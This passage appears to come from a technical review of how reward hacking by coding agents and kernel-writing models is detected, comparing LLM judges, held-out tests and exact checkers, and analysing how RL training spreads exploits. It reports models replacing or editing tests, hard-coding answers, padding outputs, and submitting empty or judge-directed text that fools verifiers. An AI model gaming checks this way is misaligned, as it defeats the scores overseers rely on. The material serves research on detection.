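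This judge isn't given the tests, so it can miss exploits. GPT-5 missed two in this study, both on a problem with an incorrect test case. Code written to match the incorrect answer can look like an honest mistake to a judge that doesn't have the test's expected output.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave their judge, GPT-5.4, much more information: the problem, the original and final tests, a structural comparison of the two, the final files and the results of running them. The judge labelled programs written by Qwen3-8B, a small model that they had prompted to take shortcuts. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with 95.9% of the labels it checked, and people who audited 305 cases with help from a language model agreed with 97.0%. The task was fairly easy. When the agent could edit the tests, 98.2% of the exploits involved changing them, which a plain file comparison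 would have revealed.

Jiang and colleagues also separate attempted exploits from successful ones. An attempt succeeds if the program passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones. In 150 runs, the agent added special cases for the visible inputs, but its program also passed the hidden tests, so a judge asked only about successful exploits should pass these runs. A developer who wants to know how often a policy tries to cheat should also send the judge programs that fail the visible tests. Jiang and colleagues at first judged only programs that passed the visible tests or changed them, and later found 8,413 more attempts among the rest.

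Some exploits appear only in the record of what the agent did. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an agent must predict labels that are really coin flips. No honest method can do better than 50% on new data, but an agent can try many models, score each on the public test set and keep the one that scores highest by chance. The final program may look like an ordinary classifier, so the judges received the files the agent read and wrote, its calls to the scorer, and its scores on both the public test set and a hidden one. In all 41 runs of this task that two judges labelled as exploitation, the evidence came from the agent's actions and was not directly visible in the final code.

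### Three kinds of wrong verdict

Like any checker, a language model judge can miss an exploit (a false accept) or flag legitimate work as one (a false reject). It can also reach the right verdict for the wrong reason.

A judge might reject the ReLU kernel because the code checks for a particular shape. The verdict would be correct, but the kernel's actual fault is that it doesn't set negative numbers to zero. The same reasoning would lead the judge to reject GPT-5.5's legitimate 64-channel kernel, which two judges did call a hack, and to accept a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged at every shape. If most exploits in a test set check for a shape, this judge would be highly accurate on it, and only its explanations would show that its reasoning was wrong.

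Gabor and colleagues describe a similar confusion. Two of GPT-5's false alarms were for programs that calculated the correct answer and then adjusted the number of decimal places to match particular test cases. These special cases looked like hard-coded answers but affected only the formatting, on which the tester was arbitrarily strict.

### Combining several verdicts

GSO, a benchmark in which models speed up real software libraries, uses a voting system called HackDetector. For each patch that passes GSO's tests, the system gives GPT-5 the relevant tests, an expert's patch, the model's patch and a short set of criteria. GPT-5 judges the model's patch several times independently, and the system uses the majority verdict. Its confidence score is the share of votes for that verdict, such as 0.8 for four votes out of five, and measures how consistent the judgments are rather than how accurate.

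Gabor and colleagues sent a program to a human reviewer if any of five judges flagged it, which catches more exploits but gives people more programs to review. For some analyses, Prasad and colleagues used only the 681 runs that both of their judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, labelled as exploitation. Requiring agreement reduces false alarms but misses more exploits.

The two judges agreed on 93.6% of 1,258 runs, but raw agreement can be misleading when most work is honest. On the coin-flip task, one judge flagged 11.7% of runs and the other 21.0%. Two judges that flagged runs at random at those rates would agree

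0.117 × 0.210 + 0.883 × 0.790 ≈ 72%

of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judges achieve. They agreed on 86.4% of these runs, so

κ = (0.864 − 0.722) / (1 − 0.722) ≈ 0.51,

close to the 0.52 that Prasad and colleagues report. The κ for all three tasks together was 0.87. The judges did worse on the coin-flip task because they set different limits on how far above 50% a score could rise by luck, which the prompt had not specified.

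Two judges can agree and both be wrong. People labelled a small set of deliberately difficult runs. The two judges agreed with each other on 23 of these, but the human labels differed from their verdict on five of the 23. The sample is too small and too hard to estimate the judges' overall accuracy, but it shows that agreement between two models can't replace human labels.

Prasad and colleagues found no significant leniency by judges towards models from their own developer. GLM-5.2, a third judge from a model family outside the experiment, flagged 59.5% of runs, compared with an average of 57.1% for the original two judges.

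A vote from a language model costs much less than a proof. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) estimate in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* that judging a record of about 10,000 tokens with GPT-5.4 costs roughly one US cent. At that price, one vote on each of a million attempts would cost about $10,000, compared with $73 million for LARK's proofs.

### Judges, held-out tests and file checks in EvilGenie

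Gabor and colleagues compared judges with two simpler methods on 154 hard programming problems. The agent could view and edit the visible tests and the script that ran them. For the first method, the team held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten, and flagged any program that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. For the second, they flagged any change to the test files. People then reviewed the flagged work.

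The first two rows below cover agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The last row covers only the 308 programs from the OpenAI and Anthropic agents.

| Method | Exploits caught | Other work flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 4 honest programs and 3 heuristics |
| Test-file edit detection | 1 of 14 | At least 5 deletions of the test script |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 | 3 programs |

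The held-out tests raised false alarms when an honest program was too slow or failed on an unusual case. They also missed exploits, since some hard-coded programs failed even the visible tests and could not be identified by comparing visible and hidden results. Claude Code produced three heuristics that passed every test because the hidden tests came from the same limited collection as the visible ones and did not cover the inputs on which the heuristics failed.

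The file check could detect only tampering with the test files, which most exploits did not involve. Google's agent deleted the test script several times, but only after its program had passed, apparently because it had been trained to clean up temporary files. The reviewers called this undesirable but not reward exploitation, since it did not raise the score.

Gabor and colleagues found the judges more effective because a judge can recognise a list of stored answers in the code whether or not the program passes. Most of the models made few errors on the 145 problems with sound tests. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 made none, while the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo missed four exploits. The other nine problems had faulty tests or rejected valid answers, and even the reviewers found many of these cases debatable.

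The comparison probably favours the judges. People reviewed only the programs that at least one method had flagged and a sample of the rest, so an exploit that every judge and every other check missed would rarely be counted. With only 12 exploits, the differences among the better judges also mean little. Gabor and colleagues still consider held-out tests useful as an inexpensive filter before the judge.

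### Judging attempts side by side

Results on a larger benchmark are much less favourable. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) presents 517 records of coding sessions, 249 of them honest. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the sessions, with instructions to make the exploits subtle, and three software engineers checked them. The exploits fall into 54 categories under four headings: manipulating tests, degrading the solution's quality, exploiting information in the task, and interfering with the environment where the code runs.

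Each judge received either one session alone or a group of five or ten. GPT-5.2, the best judge, had a detection rate of 45% on single sessions and 63% with comparison cases. Claude Opus 4.5 gained the most, improving by 34 percentage points between single sessions and groups of ten. Most of the benefit came from moving from one session to five. Judges also did better when groups contained more honest sessions, which suggests that they used those sessions as a standard for normal work. In reinforcement learning, the policy's other attempts at the same task are readily available as comparison cases, though they would be less useful if most of them were exploits.

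Deshpande and colleagues define the "detection rate" as a macro F1 score, the average of the F1 scores for exploits and for honest work, but they also describe 63% as the share of exploits that GPT-5.2 caught. On the full set of 517 sessions, a judge that flagged nothing would score about 33%, and one that tossed a coin about 50%. GPT-5.2's 45% on single sessions is therefore very poor. The low scores seem to come mainly from missed exploits. When Claude Opus 4.5 judged sessions one at a time, every session it flagged contained an exploit, but it flagged very few.

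Deshpande and colleagues read 34 sessions for each judge and found three recurring mistakes:

- The judge trusted the user in the session. When the user accepted the work, the judge often reasoned that "the user explicitly accepted this" and passed it, although the user had simply failed to notice the exploit.
- The judge trusted an agent that was open about a shortcut, such as one that admitted its code was inefficient.
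- The judge treated an exploit as poor engineering, and a more specific prompt did not correct this.

The third mistake partly reflects a dispute over what counts as an exploit. The benchmark counts excessive comments, copied blocks of code and needlessly slow algorithms as exploits when they serve to satisfy a metric. A careless agent can write the same code, and a judge may have no evidence to distinguish carelessness from exploitation.

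When the judges were right, they usually quoted specific code, worked out what it would do and compared it with what a legitimate solution would look like.

The study also checked whether judges were right for the right reason, using a "match rate" that compares a judge's description of an exploit with the category that people assigned. For GPT-5.2 on single sessions, the rate was 61% among the exploits correctly identified, though the range for all the models is given elsewhere in the paper as 35% to 41%. Matches were common for mechanical exploits, such as altered tests, and rare for those that depend on the purpose of the task, such as misuse of leaked information. These figures may be too high, because another language model decided what matched after being shown the correct category and told to be generous.

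Voting across models may not fix such errors. The three best judges agreed with one another on 90.9% of verdicts, and repeated runs of the same model agreed on 90.1%. If different models make mostly the same mistakes, a panel will correct few more errors than repeated votes by one model.

### How much judges rely on the agent's commentary

An agent often explains its actions as it works, and a judge may respond to the explanation instead of the behaviour. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Terminal Wrench* with 3,632 exploits by command-line agents. GPT-5.4 gave each record a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and the team set the threshold to flag 5% of 2,352 honest runs.

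The judge caught 82% of the exploits when it saw the agent's full commentary, 62% when another model had rewritten the commentary to remove explicit mentions of hacking, and 44% when it saw only the actions and their results.

The 82% figure is weak evidence of how well the judge would detect exploits in ordinary use. The team had produced these exploits by telling the agents to look for ways around the tests, and the full records still contained references to that instruction. Belenky and colleagues found that a simple word-counting classifier that read only the first two actions separated exploits from honest runs about as well as GPT-5.4 did. They also flagged about a third of the rewritten records as still referring to the agent's assigned role. The 44% figure has a different problem, because the judge was comparing exploits stripped of commentary with honest runs that kept theirs.

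METR (2025) reached a different result with MALT, a collection of agent records that people had reviewed. Its best judges caught 80% to 90% of bad behaviour at the same 5% false alarm rate, and access to the agent's private reasoning made little difference for reward exploitation. METR attributes this to exploits having to appear in the output, for example in the code. The two studies are compatible because METR withheld only the private reasoning, while Bercovich and colleagues also removed the agent's ordinary messages. But METR found many of its 103 unprompted exploits by looking for unusual scores and searching for words such as "cheating" and "hack", so the collection probably contains too many obvious cases.

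### The choice of judge and task

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026), the newest comparison of judges, gives every judge the same prompt and the same responses. The responses came from a small model, Qwen3-4B, before and after training that taught it to exploit its reward. No judge took part in that training. The prompt describes how the scorer works without naming the loophole, and includes an instruction not to treat the response's comments as reliable. Each judge gives a score from 0 to 10. The team turned these scores into verdicts using a separate threshold for each judge, aiming to flag no more than 5% of honest work.

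| Task and exploit | Judge | Exploits caught | Honest work flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code that replaces its own tests | Kimi K2.5 | 87% | 4.7% |
| Code that replaces its own tests | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 84% | 11.1% |
| Code that replaces its own tests | Qwen3 235B | 67% | 3.5% |
| Code that replaces its own tests | GLM 5.1 | 67% | 4.2% |
| Medical answers that agree with a patient's wrong guess | Qwen3 235B | 14% | 3.2% |
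| Biographies padded with invented facts | Qwen3 235B | 29% | 25.4% |

Changing the judge raised detection on code from 67% to 87%. Changing the task made a larger difference, as Qwen3 235B's detection rate fell from 67% on code to 14% on medical answers. Code that replaces its tests looks suspicious, but a medical answer that agrees with the patient looks ordinary to a judge that doesn't know the correct diagnosis. Letting Qwen3 235B reason before answering did not help on medical answers or biographies, though the biography figures are less certain because they come from only 93 responses.

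Longer and more complicated work also makes detection harder. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) created tasks in which the tests contradict the written instructions, for example by changing an expected answer from 2 to 3. An agent that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass is a violation and no one has to label it. Judges detected 86% to 89% of the violations in short single-file programs, but only 42% to 65% in large multi-file software projects. Length and complexity may explain much of the difference between EvilGenie's results and those of Deshpande and colleagues, whose sessions averaged 26 messages. Most kernels are closer in length to the single-file programs, but a judge that must also read a long optimisation log has a harder task.

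The judges' results depend partly on how their prompt defines exploitation. In BaitBench, agents often read the test labels, although their instructions forbade it. The judges were instructed to record this as a concern but to count it as exploitation only if it affected the submitted solution. This helps explain why they flagged only 16.3% of runs on the coin-flip task, compared with 82.5% and 72.5% on the other two. A developer who wanted to penalise any access to the labels would need a different prompt and would get a higher figure from the same runs.

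In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026), two annotators labelled 120 items, some for exploitation and others for whether a text openly described an exploit. The annotators agreed with each other on 93% of the items, and the language-model judges agreed with them in 88% of comparisons. Against the human labels, the judges had 91% precision and 86% recall. Each combination of judge and setting had only 15 items, too few to show which judges were reliable.

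## The same kernels under all three checks

Zhang and colleagues ran the hidden tests in KernelBench-Verified, then had two judges read 453 kernels that had passed them and also ran faster than PyTorch with TF32 switched on. They published code from six of these kernels, with both judges' reasons, so these six can be compared under all three kinds of check.

Zhang and colleagues did not run an exact semantic checker, so every exact verdict in this section is inferred from the printed code and the published rules of Volta and LARK.

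### The audit of 453 kernels

The judges were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Each received the PyTorch reference, the kernel's source code, and its measured speedup and memory use, then labelled the kernel as legitimate, a speed hack, a memory hack, both, or uncertain. Their instructions were to consider whether the kernel would also be correct for shapes and values that the test did not use.

| Outcome | Kernels |
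|---|---|
| Both judges flagged the kernel | 6 |
| Only GPT-5.5 flagged it | 34 |
| Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged it | 8 |
| Neither flagged it | 405 |

The judges agreed on 90.7% of the kernels, but mostly because both flagged so few. Claude flagged 3.1% and GPT-5.5 flagged 8.8%, so chance alone would give 88.6% agreement. Cohen's κ is therefore about 0.18, far below the 0.87 that the BaitBench judges reached.

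The team manually reviewed the six agreed flags, upheld four and cleared the other two as ordinary optimisations for a fixed tensor size. The paper's appendix sometimes calls all six kernels hacks, which gives a rate of 1.3%, but counting only the four upheld flags gives 0.9%.

Even the correct figure of 0.9% probably understates how many faulty kernels passed the tests. According to Zhang and colleagues, the eight kernels that only Claude flagged use incorrect algebra for transposed convolutions, but their outputs happened to fall within the tolerance. If that is right, GPT-5.5 missed eight faulty kernels, and adding them to the four upheld flags gives 12 of 453, or 2.6%. The 405 unflagged kernels may include more faulty ones. The audit also seems to have left out many fast kernels, since the benchmark's results imply about 760 across its seven models. The appendix mentions only five models.

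Most of the 34 kernels that only GPT-5.5 flagged differ from the reference in edge cases. Some use a maximum function that ignores undefined values (NaNs), while PyTorch's version passes them on. Others leave a small constant out of a loss formula. An exact checker that works with real numbers should accept the first group, because real numbers include no NaN, and reject the second, however little the constant matters in practice.

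### Hinge loss with the wrong axis

Hinge loss is a penalty used to train classifiers. For a prediction *p* and a target *t* of +1 or −1, it equals max(0, 1 − *pt*). The KernelBench problem has a square matrix of predictions with *n* = 32,768 rows and columns, and one target for each column. The reference returns the average of

max(0, 1 − *p*ᵢⱼ*t*ⱼ)

over all rows *i* and columns *j*. Kimi K2.6 wrote a kernel that uses *t*ᵢ in place of *t*ⱼ, so it matches the targets to rows. The kernel ran 8.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

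The numerical tests missed the error because the output is a single average over about a billion elements. The standard predictions lie between 0 and 1, so 1 − *pt* is never negative and the maximum has no effect. The reference and the kernel therefore differ by

(1/*n*²) · Σ *p*ᵢⱼ(*t*ᵢ − *t*ⱼ).

If every prediction were exactly ½, the terms would cancel, because each pair of rows and columns appears once with each sign. Only the random variation around ½ remains, with a typical effect of 1/(*n*√6), or about 0.000012. The loss is close to 1, so the test allows an error of about 0.002, 160 times larger than that effect.

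The hidden inputs don't catch this fault. Multiplying the inputs by −1 catches the most faults elsewhere, but here it flips both the predictions and the targets, so their product stays the same. Rescaling the inputs leaves the predictions unrelated to the targets, so the errors still average out. A smaller matrix would have worked better, because with 32 rows and columns the typical difference would be about 0.013, more than six times the allowance.

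The fault also shows up when predictions are related to their targets. Suppose every prediction equals the target for its column, and half the targets are +1. The reference returns 0, the correct loss for perfect predictions. The kernel returns 1, because half of its row targets have the wrong sign. A good classifier's predictions follow their targets, so the kernel would be least accurate where people would use it.

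An exact checker has to cover that input too, so it could not prove the kernel equivalent to the reference. It might be unable to check the kernel at all. LARK does not support atomic operations, which kernels often use to add partial sums from different thread blocks. Volta compares matching blocks, so it would need a reference kernel that divides the sum in the same way.

A hinge loss kernel can feasibly be proved correct. In *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*, Martínez and Sorensen (2026) had coding agents write verified kernels for all 100 single-operation KernelBench problems. The agents used Kuiper, a programming framework that checks proofs before it generates CUDA code. Once they had verified one loss function, hinge loss took only about 60 more lines. However, this approach requires the policy to write in Kuiper, and the kernels are not yet competitive with hand-tuned CUDA.

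Both judges flagged Kimi's kernel and correctly explained that it used the row's target where it needed the column's. Whether the kernel exploits the reward is less clear, because an honest indexing mistake would explain the code equally well. Zhang and colleagues write that the model exploited its knowledge that the test inputs were positive, but the wrong index doesn't depend on their sign. The wrong index also probably saves little time, because the predictions take up 4 gigabytes and the targets only 128 kilobytes. Most of the speedup likely comes from doing the whole calculation in one pass, which a correct kernel could also do.

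### A cumulative product that stops at zero

A cumulative product replaces each number in a row with the product of all the numbers up to that point, so (2, 3, 4) becomes (2, 6, 24). GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that fills the output with zeros, multiplies along each row, and stops if the running product reaches zero. The kernel ran 4.3 times as fast as PyTorch.

The early stop saves time because the test inputs lie between 0 and 1. The product of *k* such numbers is typically around *e*⁻ᵏ, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds results below about 10⁻⁴⁵ to zero. The running product therefore reaches zero after roughly 100 of each row's 32,768 numbers, and the kernel skips more than 99% of the work.

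Zhang and colleagues state that this happens within about 150 numbers for all four versions of the inputs. That cannot be right for the tripled inputs, whose typical factor is 3/*e* ≈ 1.1, so their product grows until it overflows to infinity. The team notes in a footnote that it dropped the tripled inputs for this problem because the reference did not give usable results, so it tested the kernel on only three versions.

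Both judges called the kernel a speed hack, but for different reasons. Claude argued that when the product never reaches zero, as with inputs of 1 or more, the kernel would wrongly leave zeros at the end of the row. This is wrong because the loop stops early only when the product reaches zero, so an input like (2, 3, 4) gives the correct answer. Once the product is zero, multiplying it by more finite numbers still gives zero, so stopping early doesn't change the result.

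GPT-5.5 correctly flagged the kernel for mishandling infinities and NaNs that come after a zero. Zero times infinity is NaN, so PyTorch returns (0, NaN) for the row (0, ∞), but the kernel returns (0, 0).

The numerical tests could not have found this difference, because they leave out inputs that give infinities or NaNs. If the team kept such inputs, a kernel that correctly returned NaN would fail, because PyTorch's *torch.allclose* treats two NaNs as unequal by default.

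Volta would reject the kernel, because whether it stops depends on the tensor's values. LARK's result would depend on how the developer describes the task. The shortcut is valid over the real numbers, where a product is zero only if one of its factors is zero. But a separate command fills the output with zeros before the kernel starts, and LARK's theorem must hold whatever the memory contains at that point. If the description leaves out that command, the skipped positions could contain anything and the proof fails. If the description includes it, the theorem is true and an agent could in principle prove it. GPT-5.5's objection would still stand, because Zhang, Nie and colleagues exclude positive infinity and NaN from their model of the GPU.

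An exact checker could therefore accept a kernel that the audit counts as a genuine hack. The audit's verdict is still reasonable, because the kernel exploits the speed measurement. For numbers close to 1, the running product may never reach zero, so the kernel would lose the advantage of stopping early. KernelBench-Verified can't detect that slowdown because it times kernels only on the standard inputs. A second timing run on numbers near 1 would test for it more directly than any correctness check.

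### A normalisation replaced by a constant

NetVLAD is a network layer that summarises a set of features by how they differ from learned cluster centres. Sakana AI's *The AI CUDA Engineer*, an online archive of AI-written kernels, includes KernelBench's reference code for NetVLAD. The code computes a vector of 512 numbers for each of 32 clusters and scales each vector to unit length. It then joins them into a single vector of 16,384 numbers and scales that to unit length too.

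If all 32 vectors have length 1, the length of the joined list is always

√(1² + … + 1²) = √32 ≈ 5.66.

Gemini 3 Flash used this fact to write a kernel that divides by √32 without measuring the length. The kernel ran 1.1 times as fast as PyTorch.

The shortcut is correct only if no cluster's vector is zero, which the kernel never checks. According to the documentation for PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.normalize*, the function divides a vector *v* by max(‖*v*‖, 10⁻¹²) to avoid division by zero, so a vector of zeros stays at zero. A cluster's vector is zero, for example, when every feature in the set equals that cluster's centre. If one cluster's vector is zero, the joined list has length √31, and the kernel's outputs are 1.6% too small.

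A numerical test would probably miss the fault even on such an input. The 16,384 outputs form a vector of length 1, so a typical output is about 1/128, or 0.0078. An error of 1.6% is about 0.00012, roughly an eighth of what the test allows. Rounding makes the fault even harder to trigger, because it would often leave a tiny vector instead of an exact zero. If that vector is longer than 10⁻¹², the reference scales it up to length 1 and the constant is correct again.

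LARK would not certify the kernel, because its theorem covers every real input, including those that produce a zero vector. Assuming that every vector is longer than 10⁻¹² would make the theorem true, but LARK allows only assumptions that the task supplies. Volta doesn't support square roots, so it would not accept the kernel.

GPT-5.5 identified the missing condition precisely. Claude also objected to the constant, but incorrectly added that the kernel scaled the vectors along the wrong dimension. Both the kernel and the reference code scale along dimension 1, PyTorch's default, which holds the 512 features. Claude therefore gave at least one wrong reason for two of the four upheld flags. A developer who used its explanation of this kernel as feedback would tell the policy to change a correct step.

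### A dimension written into the code

Both flags that the team overruled were for GPT-5.5 kernels with a fixed loop length. One was the 64-channel kernel, and the other was for a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches and describes each patch with a list of numbers. The reference lets the user choose the list's length, which defaults to 512, but the benchmark sets it to 128. This kernel adds at most 128 terms in each sum and ran 1.7 times as fast as PyTorch.

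The kernel is correct at the benchmark's setting, where every sum is complete. At the default setting, it would silently leave out 384 of the 512 terms, so both judges called it a speed hack.

The judges followed their prompt, which told them to look beyond the tested shapes and listed reliance on the test configuration as a kind of hack, but the benchmark's rules allow kernels to specialise in one shape. Two of the six agreed flags were therefore false rejects. Listing the permitted sizes in the prompt would probably have prevented them.

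An exact checker avoids this conflict because it requires the developer to state the tensor sizes first. It should accept the kernel's sums at a length of 128 and reject them at 512. Driscoll and colleagues defend fixed sizes as normal practice, noting that JAX, a widely used machine-learning library, requires them. Verifying the whole vision transformer would be much harder than verifying this one kernel, and no one has shown that Volta or LARK can handle a network of that size.

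### A reference that uses random numbers

The remaining upheld flag was for a kernel by Claude Sonnet 4.6. The task is an LSTM, a network that reads a sequence one step at a time and updates an internal state. If the user supplies no starting state, the reference draws one at random. The kernel uses zeros instead, which made it only 2% faster.

The tests passed the kernel because the starting state has almost no effect on the output after 512 steps. Both judges objected that the kernel computes something different from the reference, and Zhang and colleagues call the case borderline. An exact checker could not decide the case as written, because LARK's specification must give one output for each input and a reference that draws random numbers can give many. The developer could make the starting state an input, but the kernel would then fail for ignoring it.

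The six kernels that both judges flagged include one written by Claude and three written by GPT-5.5, so each judge flagged some of its own work. This does not show that the judges were impartial, since if a judge had passed a kernel because it was its own, that kernel would not be among the six.

### Hiding the test inputs from the model

Zhang and colleagues also tried to prevent the four upheld faults. They removed the test inputs, exact sizes and other settings from the prompts for those problems and had the models write new kernels. None of the new kernels had the earlier fault. For example, the new cumulative-product kernel used a general parallel method with no early stop.

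This is weak evidence that hiding the inputs caused the improvement. A fresh attempt might avoid an indexing mistake by chance, so a fair comparison would also need new kernels written from the original prompt. The method has a drawback too, since the team argues elsewhere that models need exact sizes to write fast kernels. It also requires someone to describe each problem's inputs by hand, so the team applied it to only four problems.

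### Blind spots of the three checkers

The table below compares the audit's kernels with other kinds of fault. In the first five rows, the verdicts for numerical tests and judges come from the audit. All other verdicts are expectations based on how each checker works. Verdicts in the exact column are for a checker like LARK, except where Volta is named, and are based on the assumption that the checker supports the kernel's instructions.

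Two of the later rows draw on Martínez and Sorensen, who found that a softmax kernel with a data race passed KernelBench's tests. NVIDIA's race detector caught the race, but it covers only shared memory. It also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix-multiplication kernels, though those reports may be false alarms. Martínez and Sorensen also warn that a kernel could behave correctly until its input contains a particular hidden value, which random tests would almost never include.

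| Kind of fault | Exact semantic checker | Numerical test | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong index hidden by averaging (hinge loss) | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| Early stop that saves time only on some inputs (cumulative product) | Accepts if the description includes the zero-filling; Volta cannot decide | Accepts | Rejects |
| Shortcut that needs an unstated condition (NetVLAD) | Rejects; Volta cannot decide | Accepts | Rejects |
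| Fixed dimension, allowed by the benchmark (vision transformer) | Accepts for the declared size | Accepts | Rejects, wrongly |
| Random starting state replaced by zeros (LSTM) | Cannot decide | Accepts | Rejects |
| Skipped step that matters only for untested values (ReLU) | Rejects | Accepts unless the inputs include those values | Rejects if it follows the code |
| Task whose reference always returns zero | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects if asked about the task's purpose |
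| Hidden trigger value | Rejects; Volta cannot decide | Accepts unless an input contains the value | Rejects if it notices the branch |
| Data race | Rejects | Usually accepts | Cannot decide reliably |
| Lower precision | Accepts | Rejects only if the tolerance is tight enough | Cannot decide if a library default sets the precision |
| Tampering with the harness's timer | Accepts if the kernel is correct | Accepts if the outputs match | Rejects if it receives the code responsible |

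## Training against an imperfect checker

Audits like the one of the 453 kernels measure a checker on a fixed set of work. Training changes that set, because each update makes rewarded work more common. An exploit that appears in one attempt in a thousand barely affects a checker's measured error rate. But if the checker accepts it, the policy can learn to produce it almost every time. The error rate then climbs even though the checker hasn't changed.

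Most of the experiments below use GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares each attempt's reward *r* with the rest of its group, the policy's attempts at the same task:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group of eight attempts contains seven honest failures with reward 0 and one accepted exploit with reward 1. The exploit's advantage is about 2.5 and each honest failure's is about −0.35, so the update makes the exploit more likely and the honest attempts less likely.

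### Rule-based and model-based verifiers in mathematics

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) compared checkers, or verifiers, for mathematical answers. A rule-based verifier uses hand-written code to decide whether an answer matches the known one. More than 99% of the answers it accepted were correct, but it recognised only 86% of correct answers on average. For example, it might reject "180 minutes" when the reference answer is "3 hours". Stronger policies received more of these false rejections because they solved harder problems, whose answers are more difficult to match.

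To recover the lost answers, the team added a small language model to recheck every answer the rules rejected. Policies trained with this hybrid averaged 57.3% on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for those trained with the rules alone. The team then fine-tuned the small model for verification. On fixed samples that the rules had not accepted, its precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

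The more accurate verifier produced worse results in training. The policy's best average was 55.6%. After about 450 iterations, its reward jumped while its scores from GPT-4o, an independent grader, fell. The policy had learned to submit text with no mathematical content, which the fine-tuned verifier accepted as correct. The hybrid design did not prevent this, because an answer passed if either component accepted it.

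Huang and colleagues then tested the verifiers on 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The original small model also accepted many of them, at rates of 5% to 26% for six representative kinds, yet no policy had exploited it in training. So a verifier's known weaknesses also failed to predict whether a policy would exploit it.

A discriminative verifier, which gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning, accepted about 1% or less of the same six kinds of answer. In a training run, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. This is only one run, but its result agrees with the test on fixed answers.

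### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an explanation for the original model's escape. Training can reinforce an exploit only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. They call the product of the two rates exposure, and scale it to one training step:

exposure = *N* × *p* × *a*.

Here *N* is the number of attempts per step, *p* is the share of the starting policy's attempts that use the exploit, and *a* is the judge's false-accept rate for it. Their product, the exposure, is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step at the start of training. With 256 attempts per step, an exploit that makes up 1% of attempts and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. One that makes up 4% and passes 50% of the time has an exposure of 5.1, so the policy will be rewarded for it about twice as often, even though the judge is better at catching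 it.

Lyu and colleagues tested the formula by training a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a judge as the only source of reward. They tracked 14 families of exploit, including meaningless text, bare claims of correctness and text that imitates instructions to the judge. The model almost never used these on its own (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they fine-tuned it to produce each family at one of three doses (0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples). They rotated the doses across three starting policies so that a family's dose did not depend on how readily judges accepted it.

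Of the 36 main runs, 24 used four core judges, nine used three judges held back to test whether the method transferred, and three were controls without planted exploits. An exploit took hold in 12 of the 36 runs, meaning its rate rose by at least five percentage points and stayed there for two evaluations in a row.

| Score calculated before training | First exploit named correctly | AUROC in the 24 core runs |
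|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| False-accept rate alone | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| Policy's rate alone | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |
| Judge's accuracy on ordinary answers | Cannot name one | 0.379 |

The AUROC is the probability that a score ranks an exploit that took hold above one that didn't, so 0.5 is chance. Accuracy's AUROC of 0.379 means policies tended to exploit the more accurate judges. Four judges are too few to establish a general rule, but the result doesn't support choosing a judge by accuracy.

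In five of the 12 runs, the first exploit to take hold had the highest product of false-accept rate and frequency in the policy's attempts, but was not highest on either alone.

Exposure also explains the earlier mathematics result. The fine-tuned verifier accepted two kinds of empty answer on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original model accepted them on 13% and 37%. When Lyu and colleagues trained the same three starting policies against each verifier on hard problems, all three policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier, but only one exploited the original. The fine-tuned verifier was again more accurate on ordinary answers (97.9% against 93.3%).

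The first exploits took hold after the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for them, so doubling the exposure roughly halved the time they took. No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs, but that threshold probably depends on the length of the runs. An exploit with an exposure of 1 would earn only about 300 rewards in the 300 steps of a main run, but it could earn enough to take hold in a longer one.

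The planted exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than a developer would expect by accident. In six further runs, the team planted only two exploits, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and exposure again identified which came first every time. The evidence still comes from one small policy and a list of known exploits, and a developer cannot calculate exposure for an exploit nobody has thought to look for.

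### Hard problems

In the main runs, exploits took hold only on hard problems, which the base policy solved in one or two of eight tries. None took hold on easy problems, which it solved in five to seven tries, even at exposures of up to 9.4.

The advantage formula explains much of this. In a group of eight where the judge accepts a share *q* of the attempts, each accepted attempt has an advantage of

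√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of attempts on hard problems, which gave each accepted attempt an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0. On easy problems they accepted 61% to 67%, for an advantage of 0.7 to 0.8. An accepted exploit therefore had about 2.6 times as much influence on hard problems, where few honest attempts succeeded. The two sets of problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

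Wong and colleagues found the same pattern in their coding task, where a policy could replace its own tests. Without a monitor, all runs on the hard problems ended in exploitation, compared with 60% on an easier set of the same size, where exploitation also began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the easier runs from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems seem to have prevented some exploitation as well as delaying it.

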